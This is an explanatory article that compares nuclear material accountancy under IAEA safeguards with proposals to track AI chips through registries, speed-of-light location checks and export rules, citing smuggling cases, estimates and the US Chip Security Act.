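# Tracking AI chips: registries, location checks and know-your-customer rules compared with nuclear material accountancy

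## How does nuclear material accountancy work, and why apply it to AI chips?

Nuclear material accountancy means keeping measured accounts of uranium, plutonium and thorium and comparing them with what is physically present. The companies that run nuclear plants keep the records, and their governments report the figures to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check them. The purpose is to find out in time if somebody has taken material out of peaceful use to make a weapon.

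Several proposals would apply parts of this system to AI chips, the processors built to train and run large AI models in data centres, such as Nvidia's H100. Some would create a registry of individual chips and their owners, and others would introduce checks on where a chip is after export. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules would require companies that rent out computing power to identify their customers. Much of the interest comes from the United States, which began restricting sales of such chips to China in October 2022 and has had trouble with smuggling ever since.

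### The accounting cycle

The rules come from *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (IAEA, 1972), known to specialists as INFCIRC/153. It is a model for the agreements that states without nuclear weapons sign under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty. A state that signs one accepts safeguards (accounts, inspections, seals and cameras) on all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities.

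A plant's operator first divides the plant into material balance areas. According to the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022), an area qualifies if the operator can determine how much nuclear material crosses its boundary in each transfer and how much is inside when a count is due. The operator then logs every change, including deliveries, shipments, plutonium created and uranium used up in a reactor, and measured waste. Applying these changes to the last count gives the book inventory, the amount that should be there.

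The state passes the figures on. Under the IAEA model agreement it reports each change in stock within 30 days of the end of the month in which the change happened. At intervals, typically once a year at a large plant, the operator also takes a physical inventory, counting or measuring everything in the area. The state has another 30 days to report the result, which includes a figure for material unaccounted for (MUF):

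MUF = opening stock + receipts − removals − closing stock

The first three terms give the book inventory, and the last is what the operator found. A positive MUF is an apparent loss, and a negative MUF is an apparent gain.

To verify a state's reports, inspectors compare them with the plant's records, watch the operator take samples, obtain duplicate samples, check the calibration of instruments and make independent measurements. The IAEA also matches shipments from one area against receipts in another, including across borders. A state that wants to export more than a kilogram of plutonium, or an equivalent amount of uranium, normally has to notify the agency at least two weeks before packing starts. Responsibility for the material passes to the receiving state no later than its arrival, so a government is always responsible for it in transit.

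At the end, the agency issues a statement for each area, giving the MUF over the period and the limits of accuracy of that figure. The limits help show whether measurement error could explain the MUF. It could explain a MUF of five kilograms if the error is fifty kilograms, but not if it is ten grams.

### How much, and how soon

Inspectors cannot account for every gram, so the IAEA uses a threshold called the significant quantity. This is the approximate amount of material that might be enough to make one nuclear explosive. It differs from a critical mass, the minimum that will sustain a chain reaction, because it allows for losses in manufacturing.

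The 2001 edition of the IAEA glossary also gives timeliness goals, which are based on how long a state would need to turn each material into weapon components. The estimates are seven to ten days for plutonium metal, one to three weeks for plutonium oxide, one to three months for plutonium still in used reactor fuel, and up to a year for low-enriched uranium.

| Material | Significant quantity | Timeliness goal |
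|---|---|---|
| Plutonium, unirradiated | 8 kg | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% or more uranium-235), unirradiated | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | 8 kg or 25 kg, as above | Three months |
| Low-enriched, natural or depleted uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 (or 10 tonnes natural, 20 tonnes depleted) | One year |

The agency may allow itself longer in a state where it has concluded that there is no undeclared nuclear material or activity.

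### Items and bulk material

How well the accounts work depends mostly on whether the material comes in pieces that somebody can count.

Suppose a store starts the year with 400 sealed fuel assemblies, the bundles of metal-clad rods that go into a reactor. It receives 60 more and ships out 45, so the books show 415. If the staff count 415, MUF = 400 + 60 − 45 − 415 = 0. If they count 414, measurement error cannot explain the difference. Either an assembly is missing or the records contain a mistake, and the operator has to find out which. Under the IAEA rule for areas of this kind, MUF should be zero and any other result calls for investigation.

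A state can cheat even when the balance is zero. It could replace a real assembly with a dummy, or borrow a real one from another site until the inspectors leave. The agency lists both among the concealment methods it must guard against. Inspectors therefore check identity numbers, look for signs that an item has been opened, and measure its radiation from outside.

Accounting is much harder at a reprocessing plant, which dissolves used fuel in acid and separates out the plutonium. The plutonium is in solution, in powder and in residues inside pipes, so the operator has to estimate the amount from volumes, weights and samples. The IAEA expects an uncertainty of about 1% (one standard deviation) when such a plant closes its balance, compared with 0.2% for a uranium enrichment plant and 25% for a separate waste store.

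For a plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, roughly the design capacity of Japan's Rokkasho plant, a standard error of one per cent is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Even if nobody had taken any plutonium, the plant could easily show material unaccounted for (MUF) of several dozen kilograms in either direction.

Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made this argument in a 1990 paper, *Are IAEA Safeguards on Bulk-Handling Facilities Effective?* The physicist Edwin Lyman retraced it in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (2005). He reports that the IAEA used to estimate the smallest loss it could expect to detect as 3.29 × the relative error × the throughput between counts. To keep false alarms down to 5%, inspectors must set the alarm at 1.645 standard errors, which here is about 132 kg. But a real loss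 of exactly 132 kg would set off the alarm only half the time, because measurement errors push the result down as often as up. For a 95% chance of detection, the loss must be another 1.645 standard errors larger, which makes 3.29 standard errors, or about 263 kg. Miller's result for Rokkasho, which implies a throughput nearer 7,500 kg, was 246 kg, more than 30 bombs' worth by the IAEA's own measure.

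If the 1% error held, monthly balances would lower the smallest detectable loss to about 22 kg per month. That is still nearly three significant quantities, and a patient diverter could take less each time. Better instruments would also help, and the 1% figure is based on operating experience from the 1970s. But even with a 0.5% error, the smallest detectable loss over a year would be about 130 kg.

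This happened at a plutonium fuel factory in Tokai, Japan. Powder stuck to the insides of the sealed work cabinets, and by 1994 the material unaccounted for (MUF) had reached about 69 kg. The instrument that measured the stuck powder was accurate only to about 15%, so the IAEA could not rule out that a significant quantity was missing, even if all the powder was where the operator believed it to be. According to Lyman, the operator resisted cutting the cabinets open until a pressure group made the discrepancy public. Getting the MUF below 10 kg then took until November 1996 and cost $100 million.

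The Thorp reprocessing plant at Sellafield in England is a more mixed case. A pipe there leaked solution containing about 190 kg of plutonium, and nobody noticed for eight months, although the operator had told an IAEA symposium in 2001 that its near-real-time accounting was in full operation. But the accountants were the first to spot the problem, in 2005, when they found a mismatch between the amounts shipped and received. Several of the safety instruments that should have detected the leak were malfunctioning.

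### Seals, cameras and undeclared material

Accounts establish what was present on the day of the count. Between counts, the IAEA uses containment and surveillance, mainly seals, with cameras to cover movements that seals cannot. Once inspectors have measured and sealed a container, they need not measure it again as long as the seal is intact. The simplest seals are single-use devices with unique markings. More elaborate ones run a fibre-optic loop through the lid, log every opening electronically and protect the data cryptographically.

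When a seal breaks by accident or a camera fails, the only way to determine whether nuclear material is missing is to measure it again. The IAEA model agreement therefore treats accountancy as the fundamental measure, and containment and surveillance, which include seals and cameras, as complementary to it.

Accountancy also has a more basic limit that better measurement cannot remove, because it starts from the state's own initial report of what it has. Under the 1972 model, inspectors on routine visits could go only to agreed points in declared facilities and look at the records. They could ask for a special inspection elsewhere, but first had to consult the state and get its agreement to the extra access. A government could therefore keep balanced books at its declared sites while running a weapons programme somewhere else.

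After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors uncovered a large secret nuclear programme in Iraq, even though the country's declared material had been under regular safeguards. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes Iraq as having nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections, and credits the shock with driving governments to strengthen the system. In 1993 the IAEA began developing ways to check that declarations were complete as well as correct, and in 1997 it adopted the Model Additional Protocol. States that accept the protocol must report on more of their nuclear industry, including uranium mines and exports of specialised equipment. They must also give inspectors wider access and let them wipe surfaces for microscopic traces of nuclear material.

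This is harder to evaluate than a material balance because nobody knows how many sites remain undiscovered. When Baker reviewed the record in 2023, the combination of full safeguards and an Additional Protocol had no known major failure, whereas the older system had repeatedly missed hidden facilities. But the agency depends heavily on tips from national intelligence services, and Lyman notes that the agency's head of safeguards conceded that the new powers could not guarantee finding everything undeclared.

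### AI chips and the US export controls

For accounting purposes, an AI chip is much more like a fuel assembly than a tank of solution. It is a separate object, the manufacturer can give it a serial number, and nobody can remove 1% of it. The number of chips in a data centre's records ought therefore to match the number physically counted there exactly.

The early part of the supply chain is also concentrated in a few companies. Nvidia designs most of the AI chips sold outside China. AMD sells competing products, and Google and Amazon design chips largely for their own data centres. These companies outsource manufacturing, mainly to TSMC of Taiwan, which makes the great majority of advanced AI chips. TSMC depends on lithography machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, produces. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply nearly all the high-speed memory that sits beside the processor. A handful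 of companies could thus provide the opening entries for a set of accounts. The chips then spread through server makers, distributors and cloud companies in many countries. China has its own producers, most prominently Huawei, and their output would not appear in those companies' records.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, introduced the main restrictions in October 2022. Exporters needed a licence to send China any chip above set thresholds for computing performance and for the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips. BIS also restricted chip-making equipment. Nvidia responded by making versions with slower connections for the Chinese market. In October 2023 BIS brought those versions under control by dropping the connection-speed test, and extended the licence requirement to several dozen other countries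 to make resale harder. President Trump partly reversed the policy in December 2025, announcing that Nvidia could sell the H200, a more powerful relative of the H100, to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25% of the proceeds.

These controls govern the sale of chips. As first written, they did not create an ongoing record of where each chip went afterwards. The tracking proposals are meant to fill that gap.

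### Where the comparison came from

The idea of treating AI chips like fissile material is hard to trace to one person. Earlier researchers had used nuclear arms control as a case study for governing AI, and in early 2023 Yonadav Shavit was developing a technical scheme that used the chips themselves to check whether developers followed rules on training. Mauricio Baker, then at Stanford University, published the nuclear comparison that April. He had found no earlier work that looked closely at how it applied to verification.

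Baker draws the analogy because both problems involve restricting companies as well as governments, and both require inspectors to check a whole country's stock of something with ordinary civilian uses. In both cases, the inspected parties have secrets to protect, and a cheater might have the resources of a state. Baker then considers the likely objections to chip inspections and asks whether governments have accepted similar drawbacks before. On secrecy, nearly all states disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. On cost, a rough calculation puts direct inspection costs at or below those of nuclear safeguards if the rules cover only the largest AI training projects.

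The optimism depends on someone first developing ways to inspect chips without exposing the data and software on them. Baker also recommends starting with a limited system and expanding it later, because all the strongest nuclear arrangements grew out of weaker ones; safeguards, for example, began with research reactors. Baker concedes that governments were less willing to pay for verification in AI than in the nuclear field because they gave AI security a lower priority, though that could change as the risks became more pressing.

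A larger difference is that Baker's report concerns treaties, in which states agree to limit AI training and admit inspectors to check compliance. US export controls rest on no such agreement. China has not committed to declaring its chips, and the United States has to work through the companies that sell them and the countries they pass through. The material balance arithmetic is easy to apply to export controls, but the controls provide neither an initial declaration nor a right of entry for inspectors.

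## What would a chip registry record, and how many chips have already gone astray?

A chip registry would supply the initial declaration that US export controls lack. It would list individual chips with their owners and locations, and somebody would have to update it whenever a chip changed hands.

### What an entry would contain

Avital Balwit's article in Asterisk magazine, *How We Can Regulate AI* (2023), describes a simple chip registry. Manufacturers already put a unique number on each advanced chip that is relatively hard to remove. The registry would list each chip's number and owner, update the owner after each sale, and keep track of damaged and retired chips. Balwit thought a government agency would most likely run it, though an international agency, an industry association or an independent watchdog could also do so.

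Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, would start the record earlier, at the factory. Shavit wants inspectors to be able to check how a company has trained its AI models by examining traces left on a random sample of its chips. The sample would miss any secret stockpile, so the scheme needs a complete directory of chip owners. Monitors would count the silicon wafers leaving the production line. The wafers would then go to other plants for cutting and packaging, and if any disappeared, whoever held them last would be responsible. When a finished chip reached its owner, its number would go into the directory under that owner's name.

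*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty with the most detailed registry entry. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. Each country would submit a register of every cluster of AI chips with more computing power than 16 H100s within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, and update it at least every 90 days. The register would list the chips' location, type and quantity, their serial numbers where available, and how they are connected to one another.

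Some of the draft's provisions resemble nuclear ones. A country would have to give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips. The IAEA requires about the same notice for plutonium exports, but the chip rule also covers moves within a country and requires approval. A broken chip would count as a working one until the treaty's technical body had certified its destruction. Without that rule, an owner could write chips off as scrap and then sell them.

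### Who would report, and who would check

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) propose in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that chip producers, sellers and resellers report each transfer to a ledger, so that auditors could work out where a chip had left the permitted chain and who was liable. It is still unclear how to attach a tamper-resistant identifier cheaply, but one idea is to use tiny manufacturing variations as a fingerprint. The researchers thought it very unlikely that anyone could build a secret factory for unregistered "ghost chips" of nearly the best quality. If a known factory under-reported its output, inspectors might catch it by putting instruments on its machines or checking its purchases of materials. The researchers were more worried about privacy and about how an oppressive government might use the ledger, and suggested that small buyers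 could be exempt.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al., 2025) proposes a narrower plan that puts the main reporting duty on chip factories. The factories would report their production volumes to a central body, and auditors would check production and distribution records, sometimes without warning.

In *Evaluating an AI Chip Registration Policy* (2024), the research group Convergence Analysis considered how the United States might run a registry alone. It thought registering chips at manufacture would be easy, because Nvidia and AMD had over 95% of the market and BIS would need to deal with only two or three companies. It thought following the chips abroad would be much harder, because the US had no precedent for making one foreign company report a sale to another. The US could try to stretch its foreign direct product rule, which applies US export law to some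 goods made abroad with American technology, and cut off companies that did not comply, but the group expected allies to object. It also thought BIS lacked the money to enforce such a policy without help from Congress.

Convergence Analysis nonetheless expected a global registry to reduce smuggling immediately. That seems plausible for careless resellers, but a determined smuggler would not file a report. The registry would still list the last owner who reported having the chip, so investigators would at least know whom to ask.

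### A chip balance

Suppose a cloud company begins the year with 10,000 chips, buys 4,000, sells 1,500 and scraps 300. At the end of the year, its staff count every chip in the building.

| Entry | Chips |
|---|---|
| Opening stock | 10,000 |
| Purchases | + 4,000 |
| Sales | − 1,500 |
| Scrapped | − 300 |
| Stock according to the books | 12,200 |
| Physical count | 12,140 |
| Unaccounted for | 60 |

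As with the missing fuel assembly, either 60 chips are gone or the records contain a mistake.

Serial numbers make the check stronger. Suppose staff compare the chips' serial numbers with the registry and find that 100 registered chips are missing and 40 chips in the building are unregistered. If 40 of the missing chips failed and went back to the manufacturer, which sent the 40 unregistered chips as replacements, 60 are still unexplained. The comparison would also expose a thief who took 60 new chips and left 60 old ones in their place, a swap that a count alone would miss.

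An outside inspector need not read all 12,200 numbers. The inspector can pick numbers at random from the registry and ask to see those chips. If *m* chips out of *N* are missing, the chance that a sample of *n* includes at least one of them is roughly:

1 − (1 − *m*/*N*)ⁿ

An inspector would need to sample about 600 chips for a 95% chance of detection if 60 were missing, and about 3,000 if only 12 were missing.

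Shavit did a similar calculation for the whole world, assuming ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Inspectors would have to examine about 232,000 chips a year to have a 90% chance of catching a forbidden training run of 10²⁵ operations within a month of its end. That would take 232 inspectors at 1,000 chips each, fewer than the roughly 280 the IAEA had in 2021. The estimate depends on chips that reliably log their own activity and on a complete directory of chips, neither of which existed when Shavit wrote.

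### Where chips are harder than plutonium

A registry's biggest difficulty would be accounting for the chips sold before it began. In 2023 Shavit warned that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of chips that governments might be unable to locate. The number is now far larger. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses figures from Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the industry, which put the world's stock at 20.2 million H100-equivalents. This unit measures computing power, so a chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two.

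Epoch AI could attribute 15.7 million of these to particular companies. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it assigned 1.12 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think much of the rest is traceable too, which would leave about a million with no known owner. But knowing who owns the chips does not establish where they are. Epoch AI had traced only 15% of the total to specific buildings, although it was looking only for large sites. Satellite images help find those. One image classifier found every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts, enough power for roughly 10,000 H100s, but missed all four smaller ones.

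Even the total number of AI chips is uncertain. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had counted some of Oracle's chips in two categories, and cut its estimate by about a million H100-equivalents, or 5%. Plutonium accountants can at least measure the material in front of them, but a chip registry that began today with the best public figures could start with an opening balance that is wrong by hundreds of thousands of chips.

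New chips would also be hard for a registry to track, because they fail and get replaced, as in the example above, and their owners resell them to companies in other countries. Huawei and other Chinese manufacturers would have no reason to report their output to a registry run by the United States.

Finally, nobody has agreed how many missing chips would matter, so chips have no equivalent of the IAEA's significant quantity. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements, seven of which include a registry of chip locations. Only three set the amount of computing power in one place that should trigger monitoring or a licence. The amount is 16 H100s in the draft by Scher and colleagues, about 100 in *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and about 1,000 in Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. The 60 chips missing from the cloud company would be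 nearly four times the lowest threshold and well below the other two.

Scher and colleagues chose 16 as the threshold because a cluster of that size would need about a week to reach 10²² operations, the level at which their treaty requires monitoring of a training run, and two years to reach 10²⁴, the level at which it bans one. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would be affected. But Scher and colleagues concede that finding clusters of fewer than 100 chips might be quite difficult, and they expect the threshold may have to fall. Unlike the amount of plutonium in a bomb, the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability keeps falling as algorithms improve.

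The relevant quantity is different again for export controls. The United States is trying to limit China's total computing power, so 60 chips matter little by themselves, but 60,000 matter a lot.

### Smuggling cases in court

The firmest evidence of smuggling comes from guilty pleas, which cover a small number of chips. In October 2025 a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner pleaded guilty to smuggling. The Justice Department said they had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. At about $31,000 per chip, that is around 5,000 chips. In a related case, prosecutors alleged that workers had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. Relabeling would easily defeat a registry that relied on labels, which is a reason to prefer numbers stored in the chip itself.

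In November 2025, prosecutors in Florida charged four people, alleging a scheme that had sent 400 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, to China. The prosecutors said investigators had stopped further shipments of newer chips.

A much larger case followed in March 2026, when federal prosecutors in New York charged a co-founder of Super Micro, a big American server maker, and two other people with conspiring to divert servers to China. Prosecutors did not charge the company. According to the indictment, a Southeast Asian firm bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers, many of which went on to China. Prosecutors allege that the conspirators got past checks on the buyer by using false paperwork and setting out non-working replicas for inspectors.

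The replica servers would be the equivalent of dummy fuel assemblies. Counting boxes in a warehouse is not enough to detect them, so an inspector could ask the operator to switch the machines on and then read the serial numbers electronically.

### Estimates of the total

Court cases cover only the smugglers who get caught. In 2023, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *AI Chip Smuggling into China* described smuggling as limited. Later estimates are much higher.

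*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Center for a New American Security [CNAS], 2025) estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The researchers used press reports and a search of three Chinese online marketplaces, which turned up 132 listings for controlled chips. Sellers who gave their stock claimed an average of about 1,200 chips for server listings and 400 for individual cards. Scaled up, this implied that about 100,000 H100s were on sale in December 2024. CNAS calls the data patchy and likely unreliable. The count may be too high if sellers exaggerate or several middlemen advertise the same chips, or too low because private deals don't appear in listings.

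Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a newer estimate that covers a longer period, through the end of 2025. Its median is 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled, which would be about a third of all the computing power in China, and its 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and investigative reporting account for nearly 300,000 of these, so the low estimate can be right only if nearly all smuggling has already come to light, which is hard to believe. However, the 300,000 includes charges that prosecutors had yet to prove and reports based on anonymous sources.

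One such report appeared in the Financial Times in July 2025. According to Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China*, the newspaper drew on sales contracts, company documents and people with direct knowledge to trace a billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips that reached China over three months. They included the B200, then among Nvidia's best chips.

Customs records offer a separate check. A September 2026 analysis on Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page compares import and export records for the same trade, much as the IAEA does with nuclear shipments. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At 2025 prices, the $3.2 billion gap would buy at most about 100,000 H100s, and fewer once the rest of the server is included. Epoch AI says only that the gap is consistent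 with smuggling. Customs records can also differ because the two offices classify goods differently or disagree about where a shipment came from.

These amounts are small compared with the global stock. Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 is about 3% of the stock at the end of 2025, and less than the million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI removed when it corrected its own count. Nobody could have found the smuggled chips by subtracting known holdings from total sales. The stock is also growing quickly. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the computing power sold each quarter was growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year. Google's chip supplier, Broadcom, shipped two million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026.

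### What Nvidia has said

Nvidia long played down the problem. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters in Taiwan that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion".

Huang took a different position before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he said, as Mollman and Feldman (2026) report in *Jensen Huang hearing*. He was under oath, as Bourg (2026) notes in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Grilled By Senators From Both Parties*. His admission included no figure, so it does not help to choose between the estimates.

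Huang said in his opening statement that he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them, and never would. According to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces blistering questions on chip scandal*, he also expressed "great confidence" that Nvidia's customers do not send chips to China. A Justice Department official told Newsweek the same day that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. But when Senator Elizabeth Warren asked Huang whether anyone in the federal government had questioned him about smuggling, he answered, "Not that I recall."

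Huang said the diversion happens further down the supply chain, after Nvidia has sold its chips to computer makers and those makers have supplied data centres and cloud companies. When Senator Andy Kim asked about the people who eventually use the chips, Huang replied that "they're not my customers" and that identifying them was a real problem.

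## Can a chip's location be checked after it is exported?

Nvidia may not know who ends up with a chip, but most AI chips are connected to a network once installed, which makes it possible to check roughly where they are. A server in a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply means the chip is nearby.

Asher Brass and Onni Aarne described the method in *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). They preferred it to satellite navigation because GPS signals often don't reach the inside of a data centre and are easy to fake. One research team built a device to fake GPS signals for about $200.

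### Timing a reply

The check has four steps:

1. The server sends the chip a random number, which nobody could have predicted, and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and returns the result.
3. The server stops the clock and confirms that the signature matches that chip's key.
4. The server halves the time, because the signal went out and back, and multiplies it by the speed of light.

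Light covers about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, then:

maximum distance = 300 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,500 km

Light in optical fibre travels at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, which reduces the limit from 1,500 km to 1,000 km. But the lower limit holds only if the signal went through fibre all the way. If a smuggler used a faster radio link, the chip might be more than 1,000 km away, though still no more than 1,500 km.

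Singapore is nearly 2,000 km from the Chinese island of Hainan, so a chip that replied to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds could not be in Hainan or anywhere north of it. The check is harder in places closer to China. Seoul is only about 600 km from Qingdao, so a chip would have to reply to a server in Seoul within four milliseconds to show that it was not in Qingdao.

A chip's owner can delay a reply but cannot make it travel faster than light, so the chip never looks closer than it is. It often looks further away, because internet traffic takes detours. In one example from the IAPS report, a message from Moscow to New York travelled 11,050 km instead of the direct 7,500 km. After experiments with real network timings, Brass and Aarne thought the strict speed-of-light test might fail to confirm a correctly declared location more than half the time.

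A verifier could reduce these failures by basing its distance estimates on typical internet speeds instead of the physical limit, but that would make cheating easier. Someone with a private fibre line, free of congestion and detours, could send a reply faster than usual and make a distant chip look close. A safer solution is to put more servers near where chips are supposed to be.

With a dense network of servers, the best algorithm in the IAPS survey had a typical error of less than 10 km. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Either level of accuracy would usually be enough to tell which country a chip is in, but not which building.

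Brass and Aarne thought the method would probably require no change to the chips except new software. They also thought that setting up a scheme and running it for several years would cost less than $1 million, about the price of thirty H100s.

### What a reply does not prove

A fast reply with a valid signature shows that a device holding the chip's key, normally the chip itself, was within range at that moment. But if somebody took a chip apart and extracted the key, a computer in Singapore could reply in place of a chip in Shenzhen.

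To prevent this, Tee and Happel proposed in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) that verifiers identify a chip by the quirks of its hardware instead of a stored key. In small-scale tests, their prototype recognised chips it had seen before with up to 100% accuracy. But a working system would have to distinguish between hundreds of thousands of chips of the same model and resist attempts to imitate a fingerprint.

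A location check also doesn't identify who is using the chip. A Chinese company can rent a chip in Malaysia over the internet, and the chip will still pass every check.

The most serious gap in location checks is that a chip cannot reply if it is switched off or disconnected. A chip that doesn't reply might be in a warehouse, broken, inside a secure facility with no internet access, or in China. Training an AI model does not require an outside connection, so a smuggler could keep a whole cluster offline indefinitely. The only sign of the smuggling would then be missing replies, which somebody could notice only with a list of the chips that should be replying. Brass and Aarne therefore recommend combining location checks with a registry.

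Another option is "region locking", in which a chip slows down or stops working unless it can confirm that it is in a permitted place. This would deal with chips that don't respond to location checks, but it would also give somebody outside the data centre the power to disable chips, which many customers fear.

Brass and Aarne expect timing checks to deter most would-be cheats, particularly companies that worry about getting caught. They are less confident about a government that is willing to spend heavily and doesn't mind being caught.

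### The Chip Security Act

In May 2025 members of Congress introduced the *Chip Security Act* (2025), as S. 1705 in the Senate and H.R. 3447 in the House. Four Republicans and four Democrats, led by Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, sponsored the House bill. The original bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on controlled chips before export. Licence holders would also have had to report credible information that a chip had gone to the wrong place or user, or been tampered with.

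A July 2025 U.S. House draft of the bill extends the deadline from 180 days to one year and adds a choice of methods. It also drops a planned study of ways to check what a chip is computing and to alter illegally acquired chips.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, a week after the Super Micro indictment (Huizenga, *UNANIMOUS*, press release). The first option in the committee's text, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026), is "periodic on-site audits or inventories at the end-user's approved destination". Commerce could instead accept timed signals to a trusted server or periodic attestations from a company that keeps secure control of its chips, or approve another method that provides enough confidence.

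Any one of these would be enough, and Commerce could choose different methods for different regions and companies. The Act might therefore not lead to any signal-based checks.

In June 2026 Huizenga offered a revised version as an amendment to the annual defence bill, the U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). Commerce would have 210 days to report on the available methods, 270 days to propose rules and a year to finish them. This version is weaker in one respect, because it requires chip security only to the extent consistent with Commerce's own recommendations, whereas the committee's text required it "to the maximum extent practicable". Commerce could also waive the requirements if it found, among other things, that they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness.

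The June text would allow Commerce to record each exported chip's location and current user, and to demand the necessary information from companies in the supply chain. This record would effectively be a chip registry, but Commerce would not have to create it. Commerce would also not have to make companies report failed checks, although the final rule could require this. The requirements apply when a chip is exported or transferred abroad, so they would probably miss chips that are already overseas and stay with the same owner.

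By early December the Act had a good chance of becoming law. Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed it and other chip measures for the first time on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed. House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include three chip bills in the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. They had not yet released the final text, so it was uncertain which version of the Act it would contain.

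### Objections and replies

The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026. It called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and one of the Act's original sponsors, gives a different account of Nvidia's view. He told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that Nvidia representatives had reacted to the technical proposals with "yeah, of course we can do this". The representatives never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked for confirmation, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

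Foster wants the bill to pass, so his account should be read with some caution. But Nvidia's own tracking software already uses signal delays to assess location, so it is hard to argue that the basic technique is infeasible. The association's objection is stronger if "untested" means that nobody has shown that the technique works at scale against determined smugglers.

Opponents also worry that any new feature that communicates with the outside world might contain a flaw that hackers could exploit, and that customers might suspect a tool for locating chips could also disable them. China's internet regulator raised this suspicion in July 2025, when it summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator pointed to calls by American lawmakers for tracking features. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or kill switches,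 and its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that building them in would be a gift to hackers.

To address the problem, the June text states that nothing in the Act directs Commerce to require a kill switch, hardware changes, or anything that would meaningfully undermine a chip's cybersecurity. This is unlikely to satisfy Beijing, because it does not forbid Commerce from requiring such things under other powers. In July 2026 Beijing objected to the plan to put three chip measures in the defence bill, calling the measures a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

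On privacy, supporters argue in the Washington Examiner that a timing check can confirm a chip's location without sending any of the customer's data. That is true of the signal, but the results would still reveal roughly where a company keeps its chips, which it might prefer to hide from competitors or foreign governments. The June text therefore requires Commerce to work out how the rules would apply in countries with strict data laws.

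Supporters also argue that better checks could lead to more trade. If the United States could see that chips stayed in Malaysia, for instance, it would have less reason to restrict sales to the whole country. "You can have your cake and eat it too," Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, says in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*. The June text asks Commerce to recommend looser export rules for chips with security mechanisms, but it does not guarantee exporters looser rules.

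### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

In 2025, without waiting for the Act, Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, free software that customers could use to monitor their chips. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the software combines server data with communication delays to assess whether chips are where they should be.

The software was optional at first. In early November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* described a report that cloud companies in the region would have to join a monitoring programme to become official Nvidia partners. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require all neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. Customers would use the software to verify the identity and location of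 their chips for audits by BIS. Nvidia also promised to continue visiting customers' sites after delivery.

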